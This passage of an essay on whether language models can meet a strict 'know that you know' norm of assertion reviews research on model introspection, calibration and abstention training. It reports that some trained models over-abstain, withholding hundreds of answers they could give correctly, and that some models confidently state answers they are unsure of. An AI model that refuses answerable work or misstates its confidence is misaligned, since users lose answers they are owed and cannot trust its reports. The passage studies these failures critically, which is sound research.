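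Even this gap may be slightly inflated. On these questions Gemma is right exactly when Llama is wrong, so anything in Gemma's states that relates only to Gemma's success will make a probe worse at predicting Llama's. But this could happen only if models have some private information about their own success.

The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from recalling particular facts. Whether a model has memorised the author of a minor novel depends on its training, while a hard sum is likely to be hard for any similar model.

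### Can models report their own states?

Private information helps a model follow a norm only if it affects what the model says. In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information did. But the advantage was often limited to simple tasks and didn't reliably extend to unfamiliar ones.

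In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a pattern of activity representing a concept to the hidden states of Claude models, then tested whether the models could detect the change. According to the summary in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the models sometimes reported that something unusual had happened and occasionally named the concept, and the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials where no pattern was added.

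In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) don't think these results establish introspection in a strong sense. They require that a report depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and that it come from a representation *of* those states. Using a hidden state isn't enough, because models do that for every task, including ones that don't involve introspection, such as classifying a film review as positive. Binder's models may meet the first condition but not the second, since they could be predicting their responses by simulating them.

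Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model could pass by detecting that its state was unusual, without identifying the cause as an injection. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Lindsey's models might do better, but researchers outside Anthropic can't run the test on them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to Lindsey. It identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention, and it treats detecting an anomaly as a possible first stage of introspection.

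Other apparent successes depend on clues in the text. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed that models can learn from examples to predict labels that researchers derive from the models' own hidden states. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input could predict some of these labels just as well. With labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a test in which models reported their "temperature", a setting that controls how random their output is. The models apparently judged it from the style of their own text, and a different model reading the same text did equally well.

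The best evidence that a model's reports can draw on the right internal information comes from a narrow experiment on preferences. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for fictitious characters with randomly generated tastes, but never trained it to describe those tastes. Early in training, its choices correlated strongly with the tastes (0.82), but its descriptions correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). After further training, the correlation between descriptions and choices rose to 0.83. Models that gave accurate descriptions also used more similar parts of the network for choosing and describing. So a model can have information long before it can report it, and the ability to report it can develop without direct training.

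Asking a model to report a state may also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate states such as happiness and interest from 0 to 9. Where ratings and probes were clearly related, the probes explained about 14 percent of the variation in ratings when read after the question, but only 2 percent when read before it. Researchers often ask models for their confidence in the same way, though these ratings were not about knowledge.

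### Predicting one's own right answers

To follow a norm of assertion, a model needs to predict which questions it will get right, not detect injected concepts. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their measured behaviour on nine tests, on topics such as knowledge, flattery and lying under pressure. When models had only a general description of the situation, their predictions were almost uncorrelated with their behaviour (+0.04). Showing them the exact questions raised the correlation to +0.24. But the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well (+0.28).

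The test of knowledge asked models to predict their scores in different subjects. After seeing the questions, models achieved a correlation of +0.43 when predicting their own scores and +0.40 when predicting those of AI agents in general. The average of other models' actual scores predicted a model's scores far better, at +0.83. The models shared almost all of the reliable variation in this test, so self-knowledge could add very little. Across the four tests that allowed a comparison, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not predict themselves detectably better than six smaller models did, although the results do not rule out a small advantage.

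Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether it could answer a question, then selected 1,149 questions that it got wrong in all 16 attempts. When its wrong answers varied widely, it gave itself on average a 41 percent chance of answering correctly. When it nearly always gave the same wrong answer, the average was 81 percent. Adding a false but related sentence before a question also raised its confidence, from 60 to 77 percent on average, while its accuracy fell slightly. The model seems to rely partly on consistency and familiarity, which often accompany knowledge but can also come from a firmly learned mistake.

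Fu and colleagues also found that teaching a model new facts doesn't automatically teach it that it knows them, in the working sense of "know". After they trained seven models on factual questions, all seven answered more test questions correctly, but six became worse at distinguishing the questions they could answer from the ones they couldn't. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B went from 39 to 51 percent correct, while its judgements of its own knowledge became little better than chance. It denied being able to answer 86 percent of the questions it would have got right.

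### Which way the errors run

Poor self-knowledge can make a model's answers too bold or too cautious. Before the extra training, Fu and colleagues measured errors in both directions by asking each model whether it could answer a set of trivia questions:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Said it could answer, when it was wrong | Said it couldn't, when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 28% | 85% |
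| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 56% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 8% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 51% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 50% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 62% | 8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 81% | 16% |

The last two columns are shares of the wrong and right answers respectively. Suppose the 3B and 32B models are each asked 100 of these questions and answer only when they judge that they can. The 3B model would give about 5 wrong answers and withhold 27 right ones, while the 32B model would give about 20 wrong answers and withhold only 5 right ones. Every model except the 0.5B and 3B more often judged that it could answer when it couldn't than the reverse.

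Current frontier models can make the same mistake on a much larger scale when the task is hard. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. Removing problems that were unclear or already solved left 87. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of them, but it solved 9. Its estimates were still informative, since it solved 3 of the 8 problems it rated between 80 and 89 percent but only 2 of the 42 it rated below 60 percent. Some of the overconfidence may come from the selection, since the model was more likely to list a problem if it overestimated its chances of solving it.

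Overconfidence is also common when models work as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before they started tasks in a computer terminal. On one benchmark, the estimates were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Models can still be overconfident after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model estimated its success rate at 77 percent after completing its tasks, when the true rate was 22 percent. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their estimates, so the poor decisions came from the estimates.

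On other questions, some models are underconfident instead. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, spatial reasoning, exact words from books and facts the models could not have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was badly overconfident overall, was slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts. Models tended to state 25 percent confidence in these answers, the chance of picking correctly at random from four options, but they were right more often than that.

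Models can also differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy on the same easy task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read figures from charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97 percent right, but GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 98 percent and Claude Fable 5's averaged 89 percent. Gemini-3.1-Pro also averaged 98 percent confidence but got only 84 percent right. The models had the answers in front of them, so these results are weak evidence about recall, but they show that equally accurate models can need different corrections to their stated confidence.

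Models also differ in what they do when they lack an answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking company, measured how often models guess when they don't know the answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed 28 percent of the time, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than three times as often. Newer versions aren't always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Better internal signals wouldn't fix this, because the model already has doubts but doesn't express them in its answer.

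### Introspection or a track record

One way a model might come to know that it knows something is introspection, in which its report depends on an internal state that shows it knows this particular answer. The results on factual questions suggest that models' internal states contain a little of the necessary information, but not that models can reliably report it.

The other is evidence from outside, such as a record of how often the model has been right about similar questions. Ben knows he can rely on his memory for timetables because he has checked it against the timetable many times. The know-that-you-know norm doesn't require him to have learned this by introspection, so there is no obvious reason to require that of a model. Singh and colleagues' conditions for strong introspection would then be stricter than the norm.

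A model can use a record of its past results only if the record is available when it answers. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, showing models their own past results raised the correlation between prediction and behaviour from +0.04 to +0.19. A different model given the same record did better, at +0.28, so the benefit came from the record and not from any special insight into oneself. Barkan and colleagues also found that some models, but not others, became less overconfident and made better decisions after failing earlier in the same conversation.

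What a model's track record can establish depends on how narrowly it defines each type of question. If a model is right about 99 percent of capital cities and 40 percent of minor novels, it has good reason to answer questions about capitals flatly and hedge on the novels. But the record doesn't show which novels it knows. Even with 99 percent accuracy on capitals, the model may not know that it knows a particular one. A defender of the knowledge norm could compare it to someone who knows only the odds in a lottery. A reliabilist could reply that the record is evidence about the process that produces the answer. If that process is reliable enough to give the model knowledge, and the record shows this, the model could know that it knows the capital.

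Records also go out of date. Ben's memory probably changes slowly, but developers can change a model's knowledge overnight. Fu and colleagues trained a model to judge its own knowledge after one update, then updated its knowledge twice more without retraining the judgement. At first it claimed to be able to answer 46 percent of the questions it got wrong. After the last update the figure was 75 percent. When they retrained the judgement after each update, the figure fell to 20 percent.

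## How a strict norm and poor self-knowledge combine

The know-that-you-know norm seems to leave language models with very little that they may say. The argument goes as follows:

1. A speaker may assert something only if they know that they know it.
2. To know that they know something, a speaker needs reliable access to their own knowledge.
3. Language models don't have reliable access to their own knowledge.
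4. So language models may assert almost nothing.

The conclusion applies only to flat answers, so it supports hedging or abstaining on nearly every question, not complete silence. It also concerns only what the norm permits a model to say. A model that tries to follow the norm but misjudges what it knows may say something different.

Philosophers dispute the first premise, and if the KK principle is true, the strict norm demands no more than the knowledge norm does. But anyone who wants to hold models to the strict norm accepts the first premise, so for them the argument depends on the other two.

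### Access to one's own knowledge

The second premise is plausible only if "access" includes evidence from outside, such as Ben's record of checking his memory against the timetable.

We can also learn a lot about a model from a short record of its answers. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked 26 open models to predict how accurately they would answer different kinds of questions about images. Without a record, their predictions were wrong by 22 percentage points on average. After the models saw their own marked answers to 15 questions of each kind, the average error fell to about 12 points. The models still made poor use of the record, since simply using its share of correct answers as the prediction gave an error of about 9 points, and an estimate that also took other models' accuracy into account was wrong by only 6. Blandfort and Pawar found something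 similar with text models, which predicted their own behaviour no better from their own past results than from another model's.

The third premise is true of some questions and false of others. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had small models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether their own answers were correct. Qwen-7B's judgements had an AUROC of 0.886 on difficult science questions, but only 0.667 on questions that invite common misconceptions. TinyLlama scored 0.363 on the misconception questions, which is worse than chance, because it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers.

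A model that almost always gets capital cities right could know from its track record that it knows the next one. If it also knows some of the founding dates of small towns but can't tell which, the norm forbids it to state any of them flatly. The argument's conclusion then holds for the dates but not for the capitals, at least if a track record can show a speaker that they know something.

A model doesn't need much introspection to treat questions about capitals differently from questions about founding dates. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models "know that they know" by letting them delegate questions instead of answering them. Introspection had a small and inconsistent effect on their choices, and the models often relied on signs that a question was difficult. Such signs could be enough to separate capitals from founding dates, but not to identify which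 dates the model knows.

How much a model may say therefore depends on what people ask it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) put each question six times to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models were right all six times on about two thirds of a set of trivia questions and wrong all six times on about 30 percent. On questions that people had typed into Google, they were always right on about a third and always wrong on more than 60 percent. Hardly any questions fell in between. Even these small models could reliably answer many questions correctly, so it is an exaggeration to say that they may assert "almost nothing", though that may be close to the truth for rare facts.

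### When a model wrongly judges that it knows

Suppose a model's best answer for the year a town was founded is 1653, which is false, but its internal signals mark the answer as known. The knowledge norm forbids the answer, but the model will judge that the answer meets the norm and give it. Under the know-that-you-know norm, the model also has to judge whether it knows that it knows. If it relies on the same signals, it will give the same false answer. It may also withhold a correct date for another town because its signals for that date are weaker. A stricter norm can therefore remove correct answers while leaving the most confident errors in place.

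Simhi and colleagues found many errors of this kind when they took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with different instructions. Between 3 and 14 percent of the new answers were wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the instructions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had said that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Between 9 and 43 percent of such errors came with high certainty, as measured by the probabilities of the model's words or by how much its answers varied. In these cases the model knew the right answer, in the working sense of "know", but was confident in a wrong one.

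Permission to express doubt helps with some errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked two models reworded versions of questions they had got wrong. They called an error a confabulation if the model neither gave the right answer nor expressed doubt in any version. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36 percent of the errors were confabulations. The share fell to 4 percent when some of the prompts also told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, because the model then expressed doubt at least once about most of the other errors.

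The remaining confabulations were harder to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detection methods missed 34 percent of confabulations without the extra instruction and 50 percent with it. This would be expected if the model dropped errors that showed signs of uncertainty and kept those that looked like knowledge. With or without the instruction, more than 60 percent of the errors were on questions that the model answered correctly in some other version.

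### Who applies the norm

A strict norm can have different effects depending on whether the model applies it by its own judgement or a developer applies it from outside. The badly calibrated model discussed earlier gives every right answer 99 percent confidence and every wrong one 98 percent. If it is told to answer only when it is at least 95 percent confident, it will answer every question, including the ones it gets wrong. A developer who has measured its confidence can instead set the threshold between 98 and 99 percent to exclude the errors.

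A confidence threshold set outside the model can therefore correct for a model that generally answers too often or too rarely, but not for one that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

When a prompt states a threshold, the model still has to apply it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models on this with 1,000 short factual questions. Some prompts give a scoring rule under which abstaining earns as many points as answering with a certain chance of being right would earn on average, so a model should answer only when its own chance is higher. Other prompts tell the model never to abstain, or give no rule. As the title indicates, a model can abstain often and still not follow the rule, because the questions it skips may not be the ones where its confidence is below the threshold.

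Models can also recognise a violation of a norm without following the norm themselves. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Most of the models rated these as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. The researchers then described a speaker's evidence and beliefs and asked what she could say. The models' answers allowed her to assert what she believed, even when her evidence pointed the other way. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. The test concerned an imaginary speaker, so it is indirect evidence about how models choose their own answers, but a model's ability to explain a strict norm is still a poor guide to whether it would follow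 one.

If a developer's threshold decides which answers reach the user, it isn't obvious who meets the know-that-you-know norm. The developer may know that the answers above the threshold are reliable, while the model does not. One could reply that the speaker is the whole system, including the threshold. Who meets the norm hardly matters to a user who wants fewer false answers, but outside filtering can do much of what the norm is meant to do without the model knowing anything about its own knowledge.

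### Checking 1,000 answers

An invented example shows how quickly extra requirements remove both errors and right answers. Suppose a model would get 700 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong if it answered them all. It checks each answer before giving it. The check passes 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. If there is more than one check, the model gives only the answers that pass all of them.

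If each check makes its mistakes independently of the others, the results are as follows:

| Number of checks | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| One | 630 | 90 | 88% |
| Two | 567 | 27 | 95% |
| Three | about 510 | about 8 | 98% |

The first check removes 210 errors and withholds 70 right answers. The third removes only about 19 errors and withholds 57 right answers. After three checks, the model still gives nearly three quarters of its right answers, and that share falls below 10 percent only after 22 checks. With checks this good, requiring one or two extra checks is far from universal abstention, but requiring an endless series of them would eventually stop the model from answering at all.

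If the checks share all their errors, an answer that passes the first check passes every other check too, so the model gives 630 right answers and 90 wrong ones however many times it checks. The model might then seem to satisfy a very strict norm while making as many errors as it did after one check.

The repeated checks in the example are only a stand-in for levels of knowledge. Each check tests whether the answer is true, whereas knowing that you know something requires a further fact about your own position. Salow's oracle shows that a speaker can gain many levels of knowledge without becoming any more reliable, and checking an answer can make a speaker more reliable even if they never consider whether they know it. The example shows what happens if a model treats each additional requirement as another test that its answer must pass.

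### Checks that share their errors

Real checks probably lie between complete independence and complete overlap. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by assuming that some wrong answers are much more likely than others to pass a check. Those that pass the first check are mostly the kind that such checks tend to miss, so each later check removes a smaller share of the wrong answers that remain.

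In one of Han's cases, a check again passes 30 percent of wrong answers on average, but the verdicts of any two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Of the 300 wrong answers above, 90 would remain after one check, about 46 after two and 29 after three. About 15 would remain after five checks, whereas five independent checks would leave fewer than one. If 30 of the 300 wrong answers passed every check, at least 30 errors would remain however many checks were run.

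Extra checks can even make the answers a model gives less reliable. In another of Han's cases, half of the answers are right at first, and each check passes 67 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones on average. Among the answers the model still gives, the share that are right rises to 79 percent after five checks but falls to 62 percent after twenty. By then, most of the remaining wrong answers are ones that pass nearly every time, while the checks are still rejecting right answers. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so his results show what could happen to a real model, but not how often it does.

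There is good evidence that models' checks share errors with the answers they are checking. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had produced each answer. After adjusting for how lenient the models were and how convincing the errors were, each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. Han also cites a 2025 study by Ken Tsui, in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5 percent of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

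Asking a model the same question again doesn't help detect a mistake if the model repeats it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question another 15 times and identified the wrong answers that stayed the same every time. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. A detection method that measures how much a model's answers vary had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for the varying errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for the consistent ones, which is roughly chance or worse.

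A different model is a better check than the same model asked twice. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time. But different models aren't fully independent. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) cites a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families judged other models' outputs. Their mistakes overlapped so much that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. Replacing one of seven judges with a separate source of verification helped mainly when the vote was close, raising accuracy by more than ten percentage points on four-to-three votes.

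### Demanding near-certainty

The checks in the example either pass or fail an answer. With a confidence score, a developer can choose how high the score must be for an answer to pass. Yona and colleagues simulated the effect of raising this threshold. They generated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and generally scored the right answers higher than the wrong ones, though the two sets of scores overlapped a lot. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated.

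With these scores, which have an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent discards 52 percent of the right answers. This error rate is a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would give about 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 12 percent of its answers would still be wrong. The AUROC would have to be at least about 0.95 for the same reduction in errors to discard less than 5 percent of the right answers.

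A certainty norm might demand much more than this. The distributions that Yona and colleagues used for their scores make it possible to calculate roughly what stricter thresholds would do to 1,000 questions, if calibration were perfect:

| Minimum confidence | Right answers given (out of 750) | Wrong answers given (out of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 250 |
| 80% | 408 | 65 |
| 90% | 84 | 7 |
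| 95% | 8 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |

At a 99 percent confidence threshold, the model abstains on everything, although it would have got three quarters of the questions right. In a well-calibrated model, a group of answers can have 99 percent confidence only if 99 percent of them are right. Here, the model's confidence in right and wrong answers is so similar that almost no group meets this condition. The argument for near-universal abstention would then be correct even if the model were neither overconfident nor underconfident.

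This result depends on the distribution of the simulated scores. If half of the questions were about capital cities and the model could recognise them as easy, it could justifiably be more than 99 percent confident in those answers, and they would pass a strict threshold. But if a badly calibrated model reported 99 percent confidence in every answer, all 250 errors would pass the same threshold.

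### Could better probes avoid the trade-off?

An AUROC of 0.71 is within the range that Yona and colleagues found in published results. In one study they cite, a method that compares the meanings of repeated answers averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. In another, the best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79. GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 when writing biographies, which depend more on rare facts. These models are now old, so the figures may be too low for the best current ones.

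They also looked at 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified, a test of little-known facts. Most leading models rarely abstained and made many errors. The models with fewer errors abstained much more and gave fewer right answers, and no model combined many right answers with few errors. This fits the idea that models can't tell their right answers from their errors well, though it could also be partly because developers reward models for guessing.

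One objection is that models already contain the information needed to separate truth from error, and researchers just need better probes to extract it. Yona and colleagues agree that looking for better probes is worthwhile, but doubt that models represent truth in the same way for all the rare facts people might ask about. They point out that probes trained on one set of statements often work poorly on another.

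Some newer results look much better, but they may not carry over to a model's own answers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROC values of at least 0.997 on one dataset for all three models it tested. If probes did this well on a model's own answers, a strict norm would cause almost no needless abstention. But on the same dataset, methods that compare repeated answers did no better than chance, although they work fairly well on ordinary questions. The false statements in that dataset may therefore be unlike the mistakes models make in their own answers. Simhi and colleagues found that this difference matters, since probes trained on a general dataset were worse at detecting a model's errors than probes trained on that model's own errors.

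Tan and colleagues' results are more relevant, because their probes had to detect mistakes in models' own answers. On trivia questions, the probes' AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 for errors that varied between attempts. This is around the level at which abstaining loses few right answers in the simulation. For consistent errors, the AUROC was only between 0.79 and 0.86. When the researchers trained the probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, the range for consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

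Adding a probe of a second model's internal states raised the AUROC for consistent errors on the trivia questions to between 0.85 and 0.93, again with training on the same kind of questions. Better probes could reduce the number of right answers that a model withholds under a strict norm, but they are worst at detecting the wrong answers that a model always repeats. A model applying the norm by its own judgement is likely to have the same weakness, since, of its mistakes, Fu and colleagues' model was also most confident in the ones it repeated.

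## What happens when models are made to abstain more

Researchers have trained models to abstain more in several ways, with results ranging from a few lost answers to models answering nothing. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) describes the clearest case of over-abstention. Its test has 1,000 questions about Minecraft. Before a model answers, a search program gives it five passages from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. That version contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about later additions to the game, such as copper horse armour, and a model should admit that it lacks the information to answer them.

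Two of the models, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, had extra training to answer only from the retrieved passages and otherwise abstain. This training raised the 3B model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 36 to 89 percent, and the 7B model's from 57 to 90 percent. But the models also abstained on 395 and 401 of the 700 answerable questions. The questions they abstained on weren't especially hard, since other models scored about 65 percent on them, only slightly below their average of 68.5 percent on all 700.

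Comparing each model with its earlier version is a better way to measure over-abstention. Without the extra training, the two models scored 43 and 52 percent on the questions they later skipped, so they lost about 170 and 210 right answers by skipping them. The training didn't make the remaining answers more reliable either. When the smaller model answered, it scored 52 percent, compared with 50 before, and the larger one scored 57 percent, compared with 60.5.

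Thakur and colleagues caution that these models were not trained for this task. Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the passages don't contain the answer, whereas this test also accepts answers from memory. This difference explains some of the abstentions, but probably not most. For 91 percent of the answerable questions, the five passages included the one the question came from, so a model that followed the Trust-Align rule perfectly would have abstained on at most about 63 questions.

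A strict instruction can have a similar effect without any training. In a smaller experiment, Thakur and colleagues gave six ordinary models a single passage per question and told them to answer only from it. Depending on the model and its settings, they declined 93 to 99 percent of the unanswerable questions, but also 33 to 78 percent of the answerable ones. When the prompt let them use their own knowledge, they declined only 5 to 19 percent of the answerable ones. The search had found the right passage for fewer than half of these questions, so a model that obeyed the instruction had to withhold things it knew, as Ana would under the know-that-you-know norm.

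### Penalising wrong answers

Other methods let developers choose how cautious a model becomes. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) proposes Reinforced Hesitation, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model has to learn from its scores alone which problems it can solve.

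Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. They made six versions, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 for a wrong answer, and scored each version under every penalty. We can work out from these scores how often each version was right and wrong. The version trained without a penalty got about 84 of every 100 puzzles right and 16 wrong. The version trained with a penalty of 5 got 66 right and fewer than 1 wrong, and abstained on nearly all the rest. It therefore made about 15 fewer errors per 100 puzzles than the version without a penalty, but also gave 18 fewer right answers.

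The versions with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 abstained on only 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles but 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones. This shows that they could tell the two kinds apart, but the method might not work as well for facts, for two reasons. First, hard puzzles are recognizable by their long chains of "if" and "if and only if", while a question about a minor novel looks much the same whether or not the model knows the answer. Second, the researchers limited the length of responses and treated an overlong response as worse than a wrong answer. Before training, about 90 percent of the responses to hard puzzles exceeded the limit, so the models may have abstained on some puzzles they could have solved with more space.

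Many of the abstentions were also unnecessary. The version with a penalty of 1 got 77.5 percent of the puzzles right and abstained on 19.5 percent. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each question until the model gave an answer, up to 64 times, it got 92.5 percent right and still less than 8 percent wrong. About four fifths of its abstentions became right answers, so the model could solve most of the puzzles it had skipped, though not reliably on the first attempt.

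### Checking what a model gets right

Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, find out what a model can do before they train it to abstain. They have the model write a response and split it into single statements or steps. A larger model then checks these against the correct solution or the relevant Wikipedia article. In biographies, the researchers delete the false statements. In responses about mathematics, medicine or programming, where one step depends on another, they cut the response off at the first error and add "Unsure from here". They then train the original model on the edited responses.

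One way to make the model more cautious is to collect several responses to each question and edit the worst one. A fact that the model gets right only occasionally is then less likely to appear in the training data. Editing the best response instead has the opposite effect.

At the strictest setting, the share of correct statements from a Llama3-70B model rose from 51 to 87 percent, but its responses were about half as complete as those of a normally trained version. Suppose the normal version makes 100 statements, 51 right and 49 wrong. The strict version would make about 31, with 27 right and 4 wrong, so it would lose nearly half of the right statements and more than nine tenths of the wrong ones.

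The model simply leaves out the facts it is unsure of, so a reader of one of these biographies may not notice that anything is missing. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried a version that hedges instead of abstaining. It keeps the doubtful parts and labels them "Unsure", so the user loses no information.

### Recognising unanswerable questions

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) sort the questions by whether they can be answered, instead of sorting the model's responses. Their training data includes problems that nobody could solve, such as one that asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. The model gets 0.3 points for responding to such a problem with "I don't know", or a full point if it also correctly explains what is missing. On an answerable problem, it gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

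Under this method, a model that can't solve an answerable problem does better by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know. Under any norm of assertion that requires knowledge, it should admit that it doesn't know. The method teaches a model to notice defects in questions but doesn't teach it to notice gaps in its own knowledge.

After training, Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters, abstained on 68 percent of the unanswerable questions in the main test, up from 9 percent. Its abstentions on answerable questions rose only from 19 to 20 percent, and its accuracy on them rose from 49 to 57 percent. But a version trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5 percent of the answerable ones right and 32 percent wrong. Abstain-R1 gave about 10 fewer right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones per 100 answerable questions than that version.

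The penalty for unnecessary abstention made a large difference. When Liang and colleagues removed it, the model abstained on 82 percent of the unanswerable questions but also on 36 percent of the answerable ones.

Abstain-R1 attempted only 73 percent of the answerable Minecraft questions. Most of this abstention came from its prompt, which differs from the one the other models received. Its untrained version attempted 76 percent with the same prompt and about 98 percent with the usual one.

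### Giving up on a hard problem

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model gets 1 point for success, 0 for an error and a score in between for abstaining. The method, GracefulRL, trains one model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction. The instructions range from "always attempt an answer" to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". As in Reinforced Hesitation, the model learns what it can do from the results of its own attempts.

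On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious instruction reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's errors from 79 to 9 percent and its successes by only 3 percentage points. The model must have abstained on nearly three quarters of the problems, but it would have solved very few of those, so hardly any of this was over-abstention. About a third of the answers it did give were still wrong.

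Working through a mathematics problem gives a model useful evidence about whether it will get the answer right. In the examples Arora and colleagues print, the model gives up after running out of time, failing to recall a technique or finding a mistake in its reasoning. A model recalling who wrote a minor novel has fewer clues. Still, some of the caution carried over to other subjects. On *AbstentionBench*, which includes unanswerable questions about history, medicine and geography, the cautious instructions produced more abstentions than the bold ones. The model's score for abstaining on the right questions, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 at the second-boldest level to 0.68 at the most cautious.

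Abstaining at random would also remove errors, but it would remove right answers in the same proportion. The following table compares each method with random abstention, using figures per 100 questions or, for HALT, per 100 statements:

| Training and test | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers lost per error removed | The same for random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B, answerable Minecraft questions | 49 → 23 | 49 → 21 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
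| Reinforced Hesitation with a penalty of 5, logic puzzles | 84 → 66 | 16 → 0.6 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| HALT at its strictest, four subjects | 51 → 27 | 49 → 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Abstain-R1, answerable questions | 67.5 → 57 | 32 → 22 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| GracefulRL at its most cautious, AIME | 21 → 18 | 79 → 9 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

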